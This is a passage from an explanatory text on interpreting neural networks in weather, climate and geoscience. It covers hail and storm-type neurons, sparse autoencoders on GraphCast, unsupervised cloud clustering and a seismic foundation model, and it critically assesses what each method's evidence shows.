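
However, smoothing also erases the pattern that a bump detector responds to most strongly, because the same averaging turns the middle of the strip (0, −1, 2, −1, 0) into 0. This loss matters less for hail, which depends largely on broad patterns of temperature and wind, than it would for bubbling cloud tops.

In the artificial hailstorm, the temperature fell rapidly with height, and the wind changed with height in a way that favours wide updrafts. Both fit the known physics of hail. Rising air stays warmer than its surroundings for longer if the surroundings cool quickly with height, so the updraft becomes stronger and can hold up heavier hailstones. A wide updraft gives the stones more time to collect ice.

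The method changes the input and tracks the effect on the network, so it gives better evidence of what the forecast depends on than a description of typical hailstorms would. However, it finds only one of many inputs that reach the target, and the basic procedure does not force wind and temperature to be physically consistent with each other. The labels also came from a simulation with built-in equations for buoyancy and hail growth, so the match with known physics shows that the network learned how hail forms in the simulation, which may differ from how it forms in real storms.

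### Rotating storms in a warmer climate

A network trained on one month of weather may have learned coincidental patterns that hold only in that month. Molina, Gagne and Prein (2021), in *A benchmark to test generalization capabilities of deep learning methods*, tested a similar network under a much larger change in conditions. They trained it to recognise strongly rotating storms in a simulation of the present climate and then ran it on a simulation of the late twenty-first century. It performed about equally well in both.

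The labels came from updraft helicity, which multiplies the speed of the rising air by its rotation (vorticity) and adds up the result over a layer of the atmosphere. If air rises at 10 metres per second with a vorticity of 0.0025 per second throughout a layer 3 km deep, the helicity is 10 × 0.0025 × 3,000 = 75 m²/s². Storms above a chosen threshold counted as strongly rotating. The network did not receive the helicity as an input.

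Explanation methods showed that the network had learned signs of rotation, which is unsurprising because the label measures rotation. They also showed that dry air at middle levels mattered to its predictions when there was moisture below. This is more interesting because the helicity formula does not include moisture. Meteorologists recognise this combination as favourable for intense storms.

Because the network also succeeded in a warmer climate, it is less likely to have relied on fixed temperatures, as GREMLIN did when it treated cold ground as cloud. But Molina and colleagues simulated both climates with the same weather model, so quirks of that model could have helped the network in both.

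### Storm types that nobody had labelled

Meteorologists also classify storms by how they are organised. A supercell has a single, long-lasting, rotating updraft, while a squall line is a long row of connected storms. Smaller storms with neither structure count as disorganised.

The hail network's labels contained only hail size, but Gagne and colleagues found that different neurons responded to different storm types. They used the strength of those neurons' outputs to analyse where and when each type occurred in the ensemble. It is plausible that the network would learn to distinguish storm types, because a storm's type affects how much hail it produces.

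The storms had no type labels, so people had to judge what the storms that activated a neuron most strongly had in common. Such judgements do not measure how many supercells a "supercell neuron" misses or how often it responds to something else.

Errors of that kind could distort a map even if the storms that activate the neuron most look convincing. Suppose a neuron gives an output of 10 for each of 100 supercells and 6 for each of 1,000 ordinary storms over mountains. The 100 storms with the highest output are all supercells. But the ordinary storms contribute 6,000 to the total output and the supercells only 1,000, so a map of the total would mainly show ordinary storms over mountains.

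The forecast may also depend very little on the neuron. Researchers could test this by fixing the neuron's output at its average for every storm and running the network again. If the forecasts became much worse for supercells but hardly changed for other storms, the network would very probably be using the neuron to recognise supercells. If nothing changed, other neurons might carry the same information, so the researchers would also have to fix several neurons together. NCAR (2019) has published the simulated storms and the trained models, so anyone can run this test.

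### Comparing internal values with experts' labels

In *Diagnosing Storm Mode with Deep Learning in Convection-Allowing Models* (2023), Sobash, Gagne and colleagues measured how well a network's internal values match storm types that experts recognise. Ten experts labelled 2,627 simulated storms as supercells, lines or disorganised storms. For 90% of the storms labelled by five people, at least three agreed on the type.

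The researchers trained a convolutional network without these labels. From a map of simulated radar echoes and a map of updraft helicity, it learned to predict whether the storm would rotate strongly in the next hour, whether it was very elongated, and whether it was longer than 75 km. The last layer before the output had 128 neurons, and the researchers grouped storms with similar values in this layer into 25 clusters. A person then looked at representative storms from each cluster and assigned the whole cluster to one of the three types. This took less than an hour.

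They compared the clusters with three models trained on the experts' labels, using 756 storms that were not in any model's training data. The table shows the percentage of each type that each model classified correctly.

| Model | Supercells | Lines | Disorganised | All storms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of internal values | 65 | 65 | 85 | 79 |
| Convolutional network trained on the labels | 51 | 31 | 95 | 79 |
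| Dense network given ten storm properties | 58 | 55 | 93 | 82 |
| Logistic regression given three storm properties | 37 | 47 | 97 | 81 |

Calling every storm disorganised would have been right 70% of the time, so the last column makes all four models look better than they are. The clusters found the most supercells and lines, but their probabilities were poor. For lines, their Brier skill score was 0.005, hardly better than giving every storm the same probability. They also gave one obvious supercell a 0% chance of being one.

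These results show that a network's internal values can separate storm types reasonably well without type labels, but the training task made this easier. Rotation, elongation and length largely define the three types, and the logistic regression did nearly as well with only rotation, area and length. The hail network had a harder task in this respect because its labels did not include a storm's shape or rotation. If its neurons do separate the types, that result is more impressive than the clusters.

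Sobash and colleagues needed 25 clusters for three storm types because the network also responded to features only loosely related to type. Each cluster was a pattern across all 128 neurons, so the study does not support the idea that each type has its own neuron.

The study also shows why a plausible map is weak evidence. All four models placed supercells mainly over the central Plains and disorganised storms mainly in the east, as meteorologists would expect. Yet the models often gave different results for individual storms, and the clusters' probabilities correlated at only 0.67 to 0.79 with those of the other models. The maps that Gagne and colleagues drew from single neurons could also look right even if the neurons misclassified many storms.

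### Misleading visualisations

Feature visualisation can fail even when the picture looks sensible. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) modified image networks so that the method produced pictures the researchers had chosen, while the networks classified ordinary photographs as before. This is possible because the half-finished images the method creates look different from photographs, so a network can process them along a separate route that photographs never use.

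The experiment is relevant even though nobody has an obvious reason to tamper with a hail network, because an untampered network may also treat artificial storms differently from realistic ones. A good safeguard is to check whether the neuron responds to real storms with the same properties but not to otherwise similar storms without them. Gagne and colleagues used neurons to analyse simulated storms, which offers some protection of this kind because the neurons evidently responded to more than artificial inputs.

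Researchers can also test the artificial storm against physical laws. For instance, air pressure and temperature at different heights must be consistent with the weight of the air above. A storm that broke this rule badly would be a poor guide to how the network handles real weather, even if it looked familiar.

### Scoring neurons against marked concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced a more objective way to name neurons in *Network Dissection* (2017). They used photographs in which people had marked the pixels belonging to many concepts, such as objects, materials and colours. For each convolutional filter, they kept the areas with the highest 0.5% of its activations and compared them with the marked areas:

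overlap score = pixels in both areas / pixels in either area.

If a filter highlights 200 pixels, an object covers 300, and the two overlap on 100, the score is 100 / (200 + 300 − 100) = 0.25. Bau and colleagues counted a filter as a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient, so a filter could count as a detector for a concept while responding mostly to other things.

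They also mixed the filters' outputs in a way that kept all the information but changed what each output represented. Far fewer of the mixed outputs matched a concept. This suggests that training had given individual filters more meaning than arbitrary combinations of them have, which is a reasonable defence of studying single neurons.

Because the method depends on what people have marked, a filter that responds equally to car wheels and round windows will look like a wheel detector if only wheels are marked. For the hail network, researchers would also need a different score, because a storm type belongs to a whole storm rather than to particular pixels. They could count how many storms of each of the experts' types the neuron detects and how many false alarms it raises.

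### Separating mixed neurons

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. This can happen when a network stores more features than it has neurons, which is known as superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and represents supercells as (1, 0), squall lines as (0, 1) and mountains as (1, 1). The first neuron then responds equally to supercells and mountains, so telling them apart requires looking at the second neuron as well.

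A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such features from a trained network. It is a small additional network that converts the original network's internal values into a much longer list of feature activations, most of which must be zero, and then tries to rebuild the internal values from that list:

internal values ≈ constant + Σ (activation of feature × direction of feature).

In the example, the directions for the supercell, squall-line and mountain features could be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The autoencoder could rebuild (1, 1) from the supercell and squall-line features together or from the mountain feature alone. Because it is trained to use few features, it would tend to use the mountain feature. It would do the same if a supercell and a squall line occurred together, and the sparse description would then be wrong.

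King and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders on small networks that classify precipitation or estimate snowfall. These were multilayer perceptrons, which have dense layers and no convolutional filters. In their simplified test networks, separating the features this way reduced the average number of inputs to which a neuron was sensitive by 33%, which is useful but leaves a good deal of mixing. In the precipitation classifier, some features corresponded to thresholds of temperature or fall speed that help distinguish rain from snow.

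*Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) argues that the standard design can merge several physical mechanisms into one feature because it applies the same simple activation function to every feature. The paper proposes learning a separate curve for each feature instead, and tests this on a weather model called SONNY.

### A cyclone feature in GraphCast

The most detailed weather example so far comes from *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025), which studied GraphCast, a graph neural network rather than a convolutional one. GraphCast passes information between 40,962 points spread over the globe and stores 512 internal values at each. MacMillan and Ouellette converted the values at the eighth of its 16 processing layers into 4,096 features, of which at most 32 could be active at each point.

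They then looked for the feature that best matched maps of tropical cyclones drawn by people. They used the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms).

The best feature scored 0.48 and the best single neuron 0.01. MacMillan and Ouellette are too harsh in describing the neuron as essentially random. Points outside cyclones outnumber points inside them by about 10,000 to 1, so flagging points at random would score at most about 0.0002. Even a neuron that caught 90% of cyclone points and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would score about 0.02. The feature is clearly much better than the neuron, but the neuron may contain more information about cyclones than its score suggests.

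The researchers also tested whether the forecast depended on the feature. They strengthened or weakened the feature at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida and left the other internal values unchanged. Strengthening it produced a stronger hurricane with lower central pressure, and weakening it produced a weaker one with higher pressure. A 50% increase led to unrealistic runaway growth, but with smaller changes the storm followed roughly its usual path and weakened over land. Wind and pressure also stayed close to the balance expected around a hurricane. Forecasts of other cyclones responded similarly.

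The storm-type neurons should be tested this way too. The test is strong evidence that GraphCast's forecasts depend on the feature, but weaker evidence that the feature represents tropical cyclones specifically. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that a feature active around hurricanes might respond only to strong rotation, in which case strengthening it would still produce a stronger hurricane. Adding the feature to an ordinary low-pressure system would be more informative, because a general rotation feature should only deepen the system, while a cyclone feature might give it a warm core or other properties specific to tropical cyclones.

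Some features had less to do with weather. A few followed the grid on which GraphCast makes its calculations, and two followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast does not receive as an input. The sea-ice match is only a correlation. Seasonal patterns alone also prove little, because the weather data already contained daily and seasonal cycles, and an autoencoder trained on an untrained GraphCast found features with those cycles too.

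### How stable are the features?

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five autoencoders on the same layer of GraphCast, changing only the random starting point. They compared the features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. Every autoencoder had a feature that followed cyclones, but its typical F1 score ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 across the five. The best feature led the next best by 0.31 in one autoencoder, but the smallest lead was 0.03. GraphCast was identical throughout, so whether a single cyclone feature appears to dominate depends partly on the autoencoder.

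The researchers also estimated how many features share the information about a cyclone. Their measure is 1 if a single feature accounts for the whole match and 4 if four features contribute equally. In the autoencoder they studied most closely, the measure was 18.5 for the cyclone's position, 59.5 for the shape of its pressure field and 703 for its intensity. The information is therefore spread across many features, and a few of them matched both position and pressure well.

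In GraphCast's deeper layers, the feature that best matched a cyclone's current position was an even better match for its position six hours later. GraphCast forecasts six hours ahead at each step, so this is consistent with the network gradually turning the current weather into a forecast. But this result comes only from comparing patterns, whereas the test on Hurricane Ida involved changing the network.

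### Tidy features from a random dictionary

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) gives the clearest warning about judging features by how simple they look. It studies AlphaEarth and Tessera, two models that summarise a year of satellite data for every 10-metre pixel of land as 64 or 128 numbers. Both are built mainly on attention, which weights and combines different parts of the input, so they are not ordinary convolutional networks.

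Benson and colleagues compared each feature with 20 groups of concepts from existing maps, such as water and cropland. On AlphaEarth, 88% of the features matched at most one group, whereas the original numbers typically matched 12. However, most of the features matched no group at all, so the 88% figure is weaker evidence than it appears that the features separate mixed meanings.

The researchers then trained an autoencoder whose feature directions were random and fixed. Its features were about as tidy as those of the autoencoder with learned directions, but it reconstructed the original numbers less accurately, leaving eight times as much of their variation unexplained.

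Sparsity helps to explain the result, because rarely active features match few concepts almost automatically. With 16 of 1,024 features active per pixel, an average feature is active on only 1.6% of pixels. Benson and colleagues counted a match if the area under the ROC curve was at least 0.65. A feature that is active on 10% of cropland pixels and nowhere else reaches only 0.55, because it is inactive on the other 90%, just as it is on the rest of the map. To reach 0.65, it would have to be active on at least 30% of cropland.

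A feature's match to one concept is more convincing if random directions match that concept less well, and more convincing still if changing the feature alters the output as expected. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also calls for such controlled experiments, in work on vision transformers, which are image networks but not convolutional.

A sparse autoencoder needs only a network's internal values, so researchers could also use one on a convolutional network. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to a network that classifies images of aircraft. No one seems to have tried it on the hail network. Researchers could train an autoencoder on that network's internal values, have experts label the storm types, and check whether the new features match the types better than single neurons or random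 directions do. Removing the best-matching features one at a time would show whether the hail forecasts depend on them.

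## Clouds and rock layers sorted without labels

Every storm in the hail network's training data was labelled with its hail size, but not with whether it was a supercell. Self-supervised networks learn without outside labels, and a separate procedure then sorts the images into groups. Two teams have used convolutional networks to sort satellite images of clouds this way, and some of their groups resemble cloud types that experts had already named. The resemblance is harder to judge than an accuracy score, partly because the procedure produces groups whether or not the clouds fall into distinct types.

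### Rebuilding an image from a short code

An autoencoder is a network with two parts. The encoder turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from the code alone. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the loss, which measures the difference between the original image and the rebuilt one. Because the code is smaller than the image, the encoder has to keep the information that helps most with rebuilding and drop the rest.

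*Cloud Classification with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Kurihana, Foster and colleagues, 2022) describes a convolutional autoencoder for images from MODIS, an instrument on two NASA satellites. Each image patch has six infrared channels and measures 128 by 128 pixels, with each pixel about 1 km wide. The encoder reduces these 98,304 numbers to 8,192. The researchers trained the autoencoder on about a million patches in which at least 30% of the pixels were cloudy.

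The loss determines what the code keeps. For example, a code for the strips (5, 5, 5), (5, 7, 5), (25, 25, 25) and (25, 27, 25) might have room for either the overall brightness or the size of the bump. If it stores brightness, the decoder can output a bump of 1 every time, and the squared error is 1 per strip. If it stores the bump, the decoder's best choice is to output a brightness of 15 every time, and the error is 300 per strip. Training would therefore keep the brightness and lose the texture. The loss that Kurihana and colleagues used also penalises errors in edges and local structure, which should help preserve texture.

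### Bringing neighbouring tiles together

A network can also learn codes without rebuilding anything. Denby (2020), in *Discovering the Importance of Mesoscale Cloud Organization Through Unsupervised Classification*, trained a convolutional network called ResNet-34 on sets of three image tiles. The "anchor" and "neighbour" tiles come from the same satellite image and overlap by about half. The "distant" tile comes from a random place on a different day. The network turns each tile into a code of 100 numbers, and the loss is lowest when the anchor's code is much closer to the neighbour's than to the distant tile's:

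loss = max(distance to neighbour − distance to distant tile + margin, 0).

The margin, which Denby set to 1, is how much farther the distant tile must be from the anchor than the neighbour is. (The published formula adds the margin outside the maximum, which is probably a misprint, because it would have no effect on training there.) If each tile's code is a single number, with the anchor at 2, the neighbour at 3 and the distant tile at 2.5, the loss is 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. If training moves the neighbour to 2.2 and the distant tile to 4, the sum is 0.2 − 2 + 1 = −0.8, so the loss is 0 and these tiles no longer contribute to training.

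In this task, the network benefits from encoding any feature that overlapping tiles share and tiles from other days usually lack. Cloud pattern is one such feature, and haze is another. Two of Denby's groups contain many tiles with a pale grey veil, probably dust from Africa. Denby points out that both groups also contain clear tiles and suggests that their cloud patterns are more common where there is dust. That may be right, but encoding the dust would also have helped the network in training.

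### From codes to groups

Both teams sorted the codes by hierarchical clustering. Every image starts as its own group, and the computer repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. For groups of sizes m and n, the added spread is

cost = m × n / (m + n) × (distance between the group averages)².

With the codes 1, 2, 6 and 8, the first merge joins 1 and 2, which increases the sum of squared distances from the group means by 0.5. The second joins 6 and 8 and increases the sum by 2. Joining the two pairs would increase it by 30.25. This jump suggests stopping at two groups, which seems sensible because the widest gap is between 2 and 6.

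However, a tidy tree of groups is not evidence that distinct types exist, because evenly spaced codes also produce a jump. If the codes are 1 to 8 and ties go to the leftmost pair, each merge increases the within-group sum of squares by 0.5 at first, then by 4, and finally by 32. Stopping before the last merge gives the groups 1–4 and 5–8, even though 4 and 5 are as close as any other neighbours.

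### Twelve groups of trade-wind cloud

Denby studied the small, shallow clouds that form in the trade winds. These clouds reflect a lot of sunlight, and climate models' estimates of climate sensitivity differ mostly because the models simulate different cloud responses to warming. The tiles came from GOES-16 satellite images of the tropical Atlantic, taken from November 2018 to January 2019. Each was 200 km wide and had 256 by 256 pixels. Denby trained the network on 10,000 sets of three tiles and then sorted 1,000 other tiles into 12 groups.

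The groups look reasonable. Two contain small scattered clouds, two contain small clouds in a regular cellular pattern, and one is almost completely overcast. The rest contain larger cells or larger broken clouds. Some tiles seem to be in the wrong group, as Denby acknowledges.

To check whether the groups differed physically, Denby compared their average radiance, the light or heat reaching the satellite, in one visible and one infrared channel. The averages differed clearly, but not when Denby assigned the tiles to groups at random. The network had seen the visible channel in training, so only the infrared channel provided new information. The radiances of individual tiles also overlapped heavily between groups. With about 83 tiles per group, the uncertainty in an average is only about a ninth of the spread among the tiles, so the averages can differ clearly even when most tiles would fit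 into several groups.

Sorting by cloud cover alone would probably pass this test too, since cloudier tiles reflect more sunlight and let less heat escape. Denby also found that the groups differed on average in two measures of cloud shape and spacing. This is better evidence that the groups capture cloud patterns, though both measures come from the same images that the network sorted.

Denby used four images a day, all taken within an hour, and set one aside for the study. The network had therefore trained on images of much the same clouds as those in the 1,000 tiles, taken less than an hour earlier or later. This matters less than the overlapping patches in the smoke study, because there were no labels to memorise, but the results provide little evidence about other seasons or oceans.

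### Treating rotated clouds alike

A cloud pattern can occur in any orientation, but an ordinary autoencoder has to store the orientation to rebuild the image. Kurihana, Moyer and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Cloud Clustering via a Rotationally Invariant Autoencoder*, found that this affected how the clouds were grouped. Two of the groups contained thick, high ice cloud, but the clouds mostly tilted clockwise in one and anticlockwise in the other. Someone unaware of this might have taken them for two types of cloud.

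The researchers replaced the loss with a weighted sum of two terms:

loss = 32 × rotation term + 80 × rebuilding term.

The rotation term compares the rebuilt version of an image with the rebuilt versions of its rotated copies, and is zero if they are all the same. A network that always produced a blank picture would score perfectly on this term alone. The rebuilding term prevents this by comparing the output with the input, turned to whichever angle fits best. The network can therefore rebuild every copy of a cloud in one standard orientation and no longer needs to store the angle.

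To test the codes, the researchers took 2,000 new patches, made rotated copies of each at 30-degree steps, and checked whether the copies ended up in the same groups as the originals. They scored agreement from 0, the level expected by chance, to 1, a perfect match. As they raised the number of groups towards 2,000, the new autoencoder's score settled at 0.9, while the ordinary one's fell. The new loss may not explain the whole difference, because the new autoencoder also used coarser images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel is about 4 km wide, so fine texture is lost before the network processes the image.

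### Physical quantities kept out of training

NASA estimates several physical properties of the clouds in MODIS images. Kurihana and colleagues kept four of these properties out of training, sorted 58,734 patches from 1 January 2008 into 12 groups, and compared the distribution of each property between every pair of groups. The table gives the median correlation between the distributions. A lower number means the groups differ more.

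| Property | Rotation-invariant autoencoder | Ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure at the cloud top (a measure of height) | 0.461 | 0.425 |
| Ice or liquid | 0.591 | 0.629 |
| Size of droplets or ice crystals | 0.692 | 0.484 |
| Optical thickness (how much light the cloud blocks) | 0.842 | 0.829 |

Kurihana and colleagues had decided that the groups would pass if at least one correlation was below 0.6. Both autoencoders passed, mainly because their groups differed in height. The groups differed much less in optical thickness, and the ordinary autoencoder did at least as well overall as the other one, so this check can't be used to distinguish a good set of groups from one that splits clouds by their tilt.

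The check is also weaker than it would be with independent data, because NASA calculates the withheld properties from MODIS measurements that include the same six channels. Colder cloud tops are generally higher, so a network that kept only the average infrared temperature of each patch would produce groups that differed in height. Properties from another instrument, such as a radar or lidar, would be a stricter test.

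The researchers ran two further tests of whether the codes contained spatial patterns or only averages. They smoothed the patches in one and scrambled the pixels in the other, then sorted the patches again. If the groups had stayed the same, the patterns could not have mattered. But the groups changed considerably. Agreement with the original groups was between 0.58 and 0.66 after smoothing, and agreement between the groups from scrambled patches and those from smoothed or unsmoothed patches was between 0.58 and 0.64.

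But a score of about 0.6 is hard to interpret, because hierarchical clustering can give different groups after even small changes in the codes. Testing a change of the same size that kept the pattern, like the grainy control for smoothed storms, would have shown how much of the disagreement came from losing the pattern.

### Sorting the clouds again

If groups correspond to something in nature, they should reappear when researchers repeat the analysis with other images. Kurihana, Moyer and Foster (2022) tested this in *AICCA* while building an atlas of ocean clouds. Using the rotation-invariant method, they trained the autoencoder on a million patches and sorted the codes of 74,911 patches from 2003 into 42 groups. They then assigned the rest of the atlas's 198 million patches, which date from 2000 to 2021, to the group with the nearest average code.

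For the test, they made 30 samples of 70,000 patches, clustered each separately, and compared pair by pair how the 30 results grouped the same 14,000 patches. Suppose one sorting of four patches gives {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and another gives {1, 2}, {3} and {4}. Of the six possible pairs, both sortings put 1 and 2 together and keep four pairs apart. They disagree only about 3 and 4, so they agree on 5/6 of the pairs, or 0.83. Much of that agreement could be luck, since most pairs are apart in any sorting with many groups. The adjusted Rand index corrects for luck, and in this example it is 0.57.

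The average index for the clouds was 0.48 with eight groups and 0.32 with 48, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The groups partly recur, but many patches that share a group in one sorting are separated in another. The test was also fairly lenient, because all 30 samples contained the 14,000 patches used for the comparison and the researchers seem to have used the same trained autoencoder throughout. Training a new autoencoder from different random weights each time would probably have lowered the agreement further.

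Kurihana and colleagues also required the uncorrected agreement to be at least 1% better than for random data, which limited them to fewer than 50 groups. This requirement is stricter than it sounds, because with 50 equal groups, two random sortings agree on about 96% of pairs, so even perfect agreement would be only about 4% better than chance.

### Why 42 groups?

The tests narrowed the choice to between 40 and 48 groups. After smoothing the curve, the researchers picked 42 because it gave the smallest difference in that range between January and July clouds in the same group. They acknowledge that this choice is subjective and that another sample of patches might give a different number. The other studies had no firmer basis for using 12 groups. Denby showed the last 12 merges for brevity, and the 2021 study chose 12 partly because such numbers were common in similar work.

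The number of groups affects what they appear to mean. In the 2021 study, four of the 12 groups mixed high, thin cirrus with low stratocumulus, which meteorologists would not consider one type of cloud. The researchers concluded that they needed more groups. With 42, the atlas separates high and low clouds much better, but 30 of the groups are low cumulus or stratocumulus, partly because stratocumulus made up 54% of the patches. Clustering tends to make more divisions where there are more data, so the number of groups for a kind of cloud is a poor guide to how many distinct forms it has.

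### Matching types that experts had named

In the 2021 study, Kurihana and colleagues compared their 12 groups with standard cloud types such as cirrus and stratocumulus. A separate network, trained on radar and lidar labels, assigned the types and was right 89% of the time on new data. In eight of the 12 groups, a single type made up more than 40% of the pixels. The match is modest, especially as some types are so common that they would be a large share of a random group.

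Open and closed cells, two honeycomb patterns in stratocumulus, are a more demanding comparison. Closed cells are cloudy in the middle and clear at the edges, and open cells are the reverse. They differ in air circulation, rainfall and how much sunlight they reflect, but the standard scheme, based on height and thickness, puts them in the same class.

In two scenes off the west coast of South America, the atlas kept the two patterns apart:

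| Scene | Open cells | Closed cells |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2003, near the equator | Groups 32 and 36 | Groups 30, 31, 33 and 35 |
| 20 July 2003, further south | Groups 25, 34 and 42 | Group 24 |

No group in the table contains both open and closed cells, so the codes evidently hold information that separates them. But the network could be using optical thickness rather than cell shape, because three of the main closed-cell groups had an average thickness of 8.4 to 13.6, compared with 5.7 to 7.1 for three open-cell groups. Kurihana and colleagues also identified the patterns by eye, in only two scenes. A firmer test would have experts label a few thousand patches as open or closed and compare patches with the same average thickness.

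The groups also divide what experts would call one pattern. The two scenes share no open-cell group, which the researchers believe reflects subtle differences in texture. But three of the autoencoder's channels measure mainly heat, and the scenes come from different latitudes and seasons, so some of the division may be between warmer and cooler scenes. The researchers' atlas spreads cellular stratocumulus over at least ten groups, although in the 2021 paper they had criticised Denby's network for spreading it over at least four.

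### A continuous map of clouds

Experts had sorted trade-wind clouds into four patterns called Sugar, Gravel, Flowers and Fish. Sugar is a dusting of very small clouds, and Gravel is small clouds arranged in lines and arcs. Flowers are larger, separate patches, and Fish are long, branching bands that look like a fish skeleton. If these were distinct types, the network's codes should form separate clumps. In *Charting the Realms of Mesoscale Cloud Organisation using Unsupervised Learning*, Denby (2023) looked for such clumps in the codes of 10,000 sets of tiles and found none.

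Denby therefore stopped sorting the codes and used Isomap to draw a two-dimensional map of them. Isomap links each code to its nearest neighbours, measures the distance between any two codes along these links, and places the codes on the map so that those distances are preserved as well as possible. Small scattered clouds ended up in one corner of the map, large isolated ones in another and cellular patterns in a third, with gradual transitions in between.

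Denby then placed tiles that people had labelled on the map, using only locations where more than 60% of the labellers agreed. Sugar, Gravel and Flowers each peaked in a different region, although their edges overlapped, so the network had found a difference between the three patterns without labels. Fish had no region of its own. Most Fish tiles were in the Sugar region, and the rest overlapped with all three other patterns. Denby convincingly attributes this to tile size. A Fish is often around 1,000 km long, so a tile 200 km wide shows only a piece of it, and the pieces look like other patterns. A better network would not remove this limit, which is the same kind as a receptive field that is too small. Chatterjee, Deneke and Crewell (2022) also treat tile size as an open choice in *Can satellite images provide supervision for cloud systems characterization?*, and compare tiles of 128 and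 64 pixels over central Europe.

A continuous map also suits clouds that change. Denby followed a mass of air for four days as it crossed the Atlantic, using a second network trained on infrared images so that it could also work at night. The clouds moved around the map in a daily cycle for three days, then left the cycle overnight and ended up in a very different region as Sugar turned into Flowers. A list of types would have recorded this as a switch at a single moment, which would have depended on where the clustering had drawn its boundary.

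Denby also compared the map with a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a forecast model. Small scattered clouds occurred in light winds over relatively warm water, and cellular patterns occurred in strong winds over cooler water, as earlier studies had found using human labels. The satellite images do not include wind speed, so this agreement is stronger evidence than a match with cloud height.

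Denby also found that the pattern of the clouds affected how much sunlight they reflected, beyond the effect of cloud cover. A simple model predicted each tile's reflectivity from its cloud cover, and the model's errors varied across the map by about 1.4%. An earlier study based on the four named patterns had found no significant effect. But the network had trained on visible images, in which thicker clouds look brighter. If it arranged the tiles partly by brightness, the errors would vary across the map even if the pattern had no effect. Repeating the analysis with the infrared network would help settle this.

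### Groups that match no known type

A group that matches no textbook category might be a discovery, an arbitrary slice of a continuum, or a reflection of something other than cloud. Kurihana and colleagues suggest that some of their groups capture distinctions that nobody had appreciated. Group 12 in the atlas, however, probably reflects sea ice. It appears near the poles in winter, and sea ice made up 16% of its pixels in January and 31% in July. The researchers found this by checking a separate ice product, and no other group seemed badly affected. The tilted clouds and the African dust are similar cases.

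It is reasonable to treat an unfamiliar group as a product of the method by default, until it passes harder tests. The group should reappear when researchers retrain the network from new random weights, and preferably also when they change the training task or tile size. It should also differ from neighbouring groups in something measured by another instrument. The agreement of 0.32 is an average over all 42 groups, so some may be very stable and others hardly stable at all. A score for each group would show which ones are stable enough to name.

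### Rock layers, salt and faults

Recent work on unlabelled Earth data has largely moved from clustering to geo-foundation models, which researchers freeze after training and test with probes. *A Seismic Foundation Model for Dense Feature Extraction* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SeisDFE, which applies this approach to seismic images, which show the echoes of sound waves from buried rock. SeisDFE is a vision transformer with 7 billion parameters, not a convolutional network, and its training started from DINOv3, a model already trained on ordinary photographs.

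The model was trained on 5.34 million images from more than 500 surveys. Like Denby's task, this one brings together the codes of different parts of the same image. A "teacher" copy of the model receives large crops, and a "student" copy receives large and small crops, some with parts hidden. The student is trained to match the teacher's output, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

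Doing better at this task did not guarantee better codes. After 50,000 training steps, places in the same rock layer had similar codes. By 100,000 steps the loss was lower, but unrelated places had also come to have very similar codes. Guo and colleagues therefore continued training with a penalty for changing the similarities found at 50,000 steps.

They then froze the model and added a single layer as the probe, which computes a weighted sum of the code at each position. They trained it to identify salt bodies and facies (zones of rock with a characteristic pattern of echoes). For a later test on faults, the breaks where rock has slipped, they used a larger decoder. The scores are the overlap between predicted and marked areas, averaged over the classes.

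| Target | Labelled images | SeisDFE | DINOv3 | NCS-2D | SFM-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 5 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Facies | 2 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Salt | 3,000 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Faults, larger decoder | 1,081 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

NCS-2D and SFM-Large are other seismic models. In the last two rows, the researchers adjusted them slightly for the task, which should have helped them. DINOv3 is the most informative comparison because SeisDFE started from it. Training on seismic images improved the results a lot for salt and facies but not at all for faults. Guo and colleagues say this is because faults are narrow, while the model's codes describe fairly coarse squares of the image.

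A score of 0.82 from two labelled sections is impressive, but the task is easier than it sounds because the sections are slices through one block of rock, and neighbouring slices look much alike. Layers also often lie at similar depths throughout a survey, so a control that used only the depth of each pixel would show how much of the score is possible without the echoes. All four models had these advantages, so SeisDFE's lead over the other three is still meaningful.

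These tests show that the codes contain easily extracted information about salt and facies, but not that SeisDFE itself detects salt or uses this information. Suppose the code at each position records only the strength and roughness of the echoes, and salt in the training images usually has weak, rough echoes. The added layer could then find salt by subtracting strength from roughness, even though no part of the frozen model responds specifically to salt. It would also mark any other rock with weak, rough echoes as salt.

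Researchers could test whether the model itself uses the information by erasing the combination of internal values that the added layer reads. If this made the model much worse at its own task of filling in hidden parts near salt bodies, and erasing a random combination of the same size did less damage, the model would very probably be using that information. To find out whether the information is specific to salt, they would also need sections in which other rocks produce similar echoes.

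## Spurious features in photographs, poverty maps and location data

A model that marked every rock with weak, rough echoes as salt would be relying on a spurious feature, and this might go unnoticed until someone used the model where other rocks produce the same echoes. In the best-known example of a spurious feature, a classifier of ordinary photographs recognised some horses by a line of printed text. Poverty maps based on satellite images are harder to judge, because they seem to depend heavily on the difference between town and countryside, which really is linked to wealth.

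### A source tag on photographs of horses

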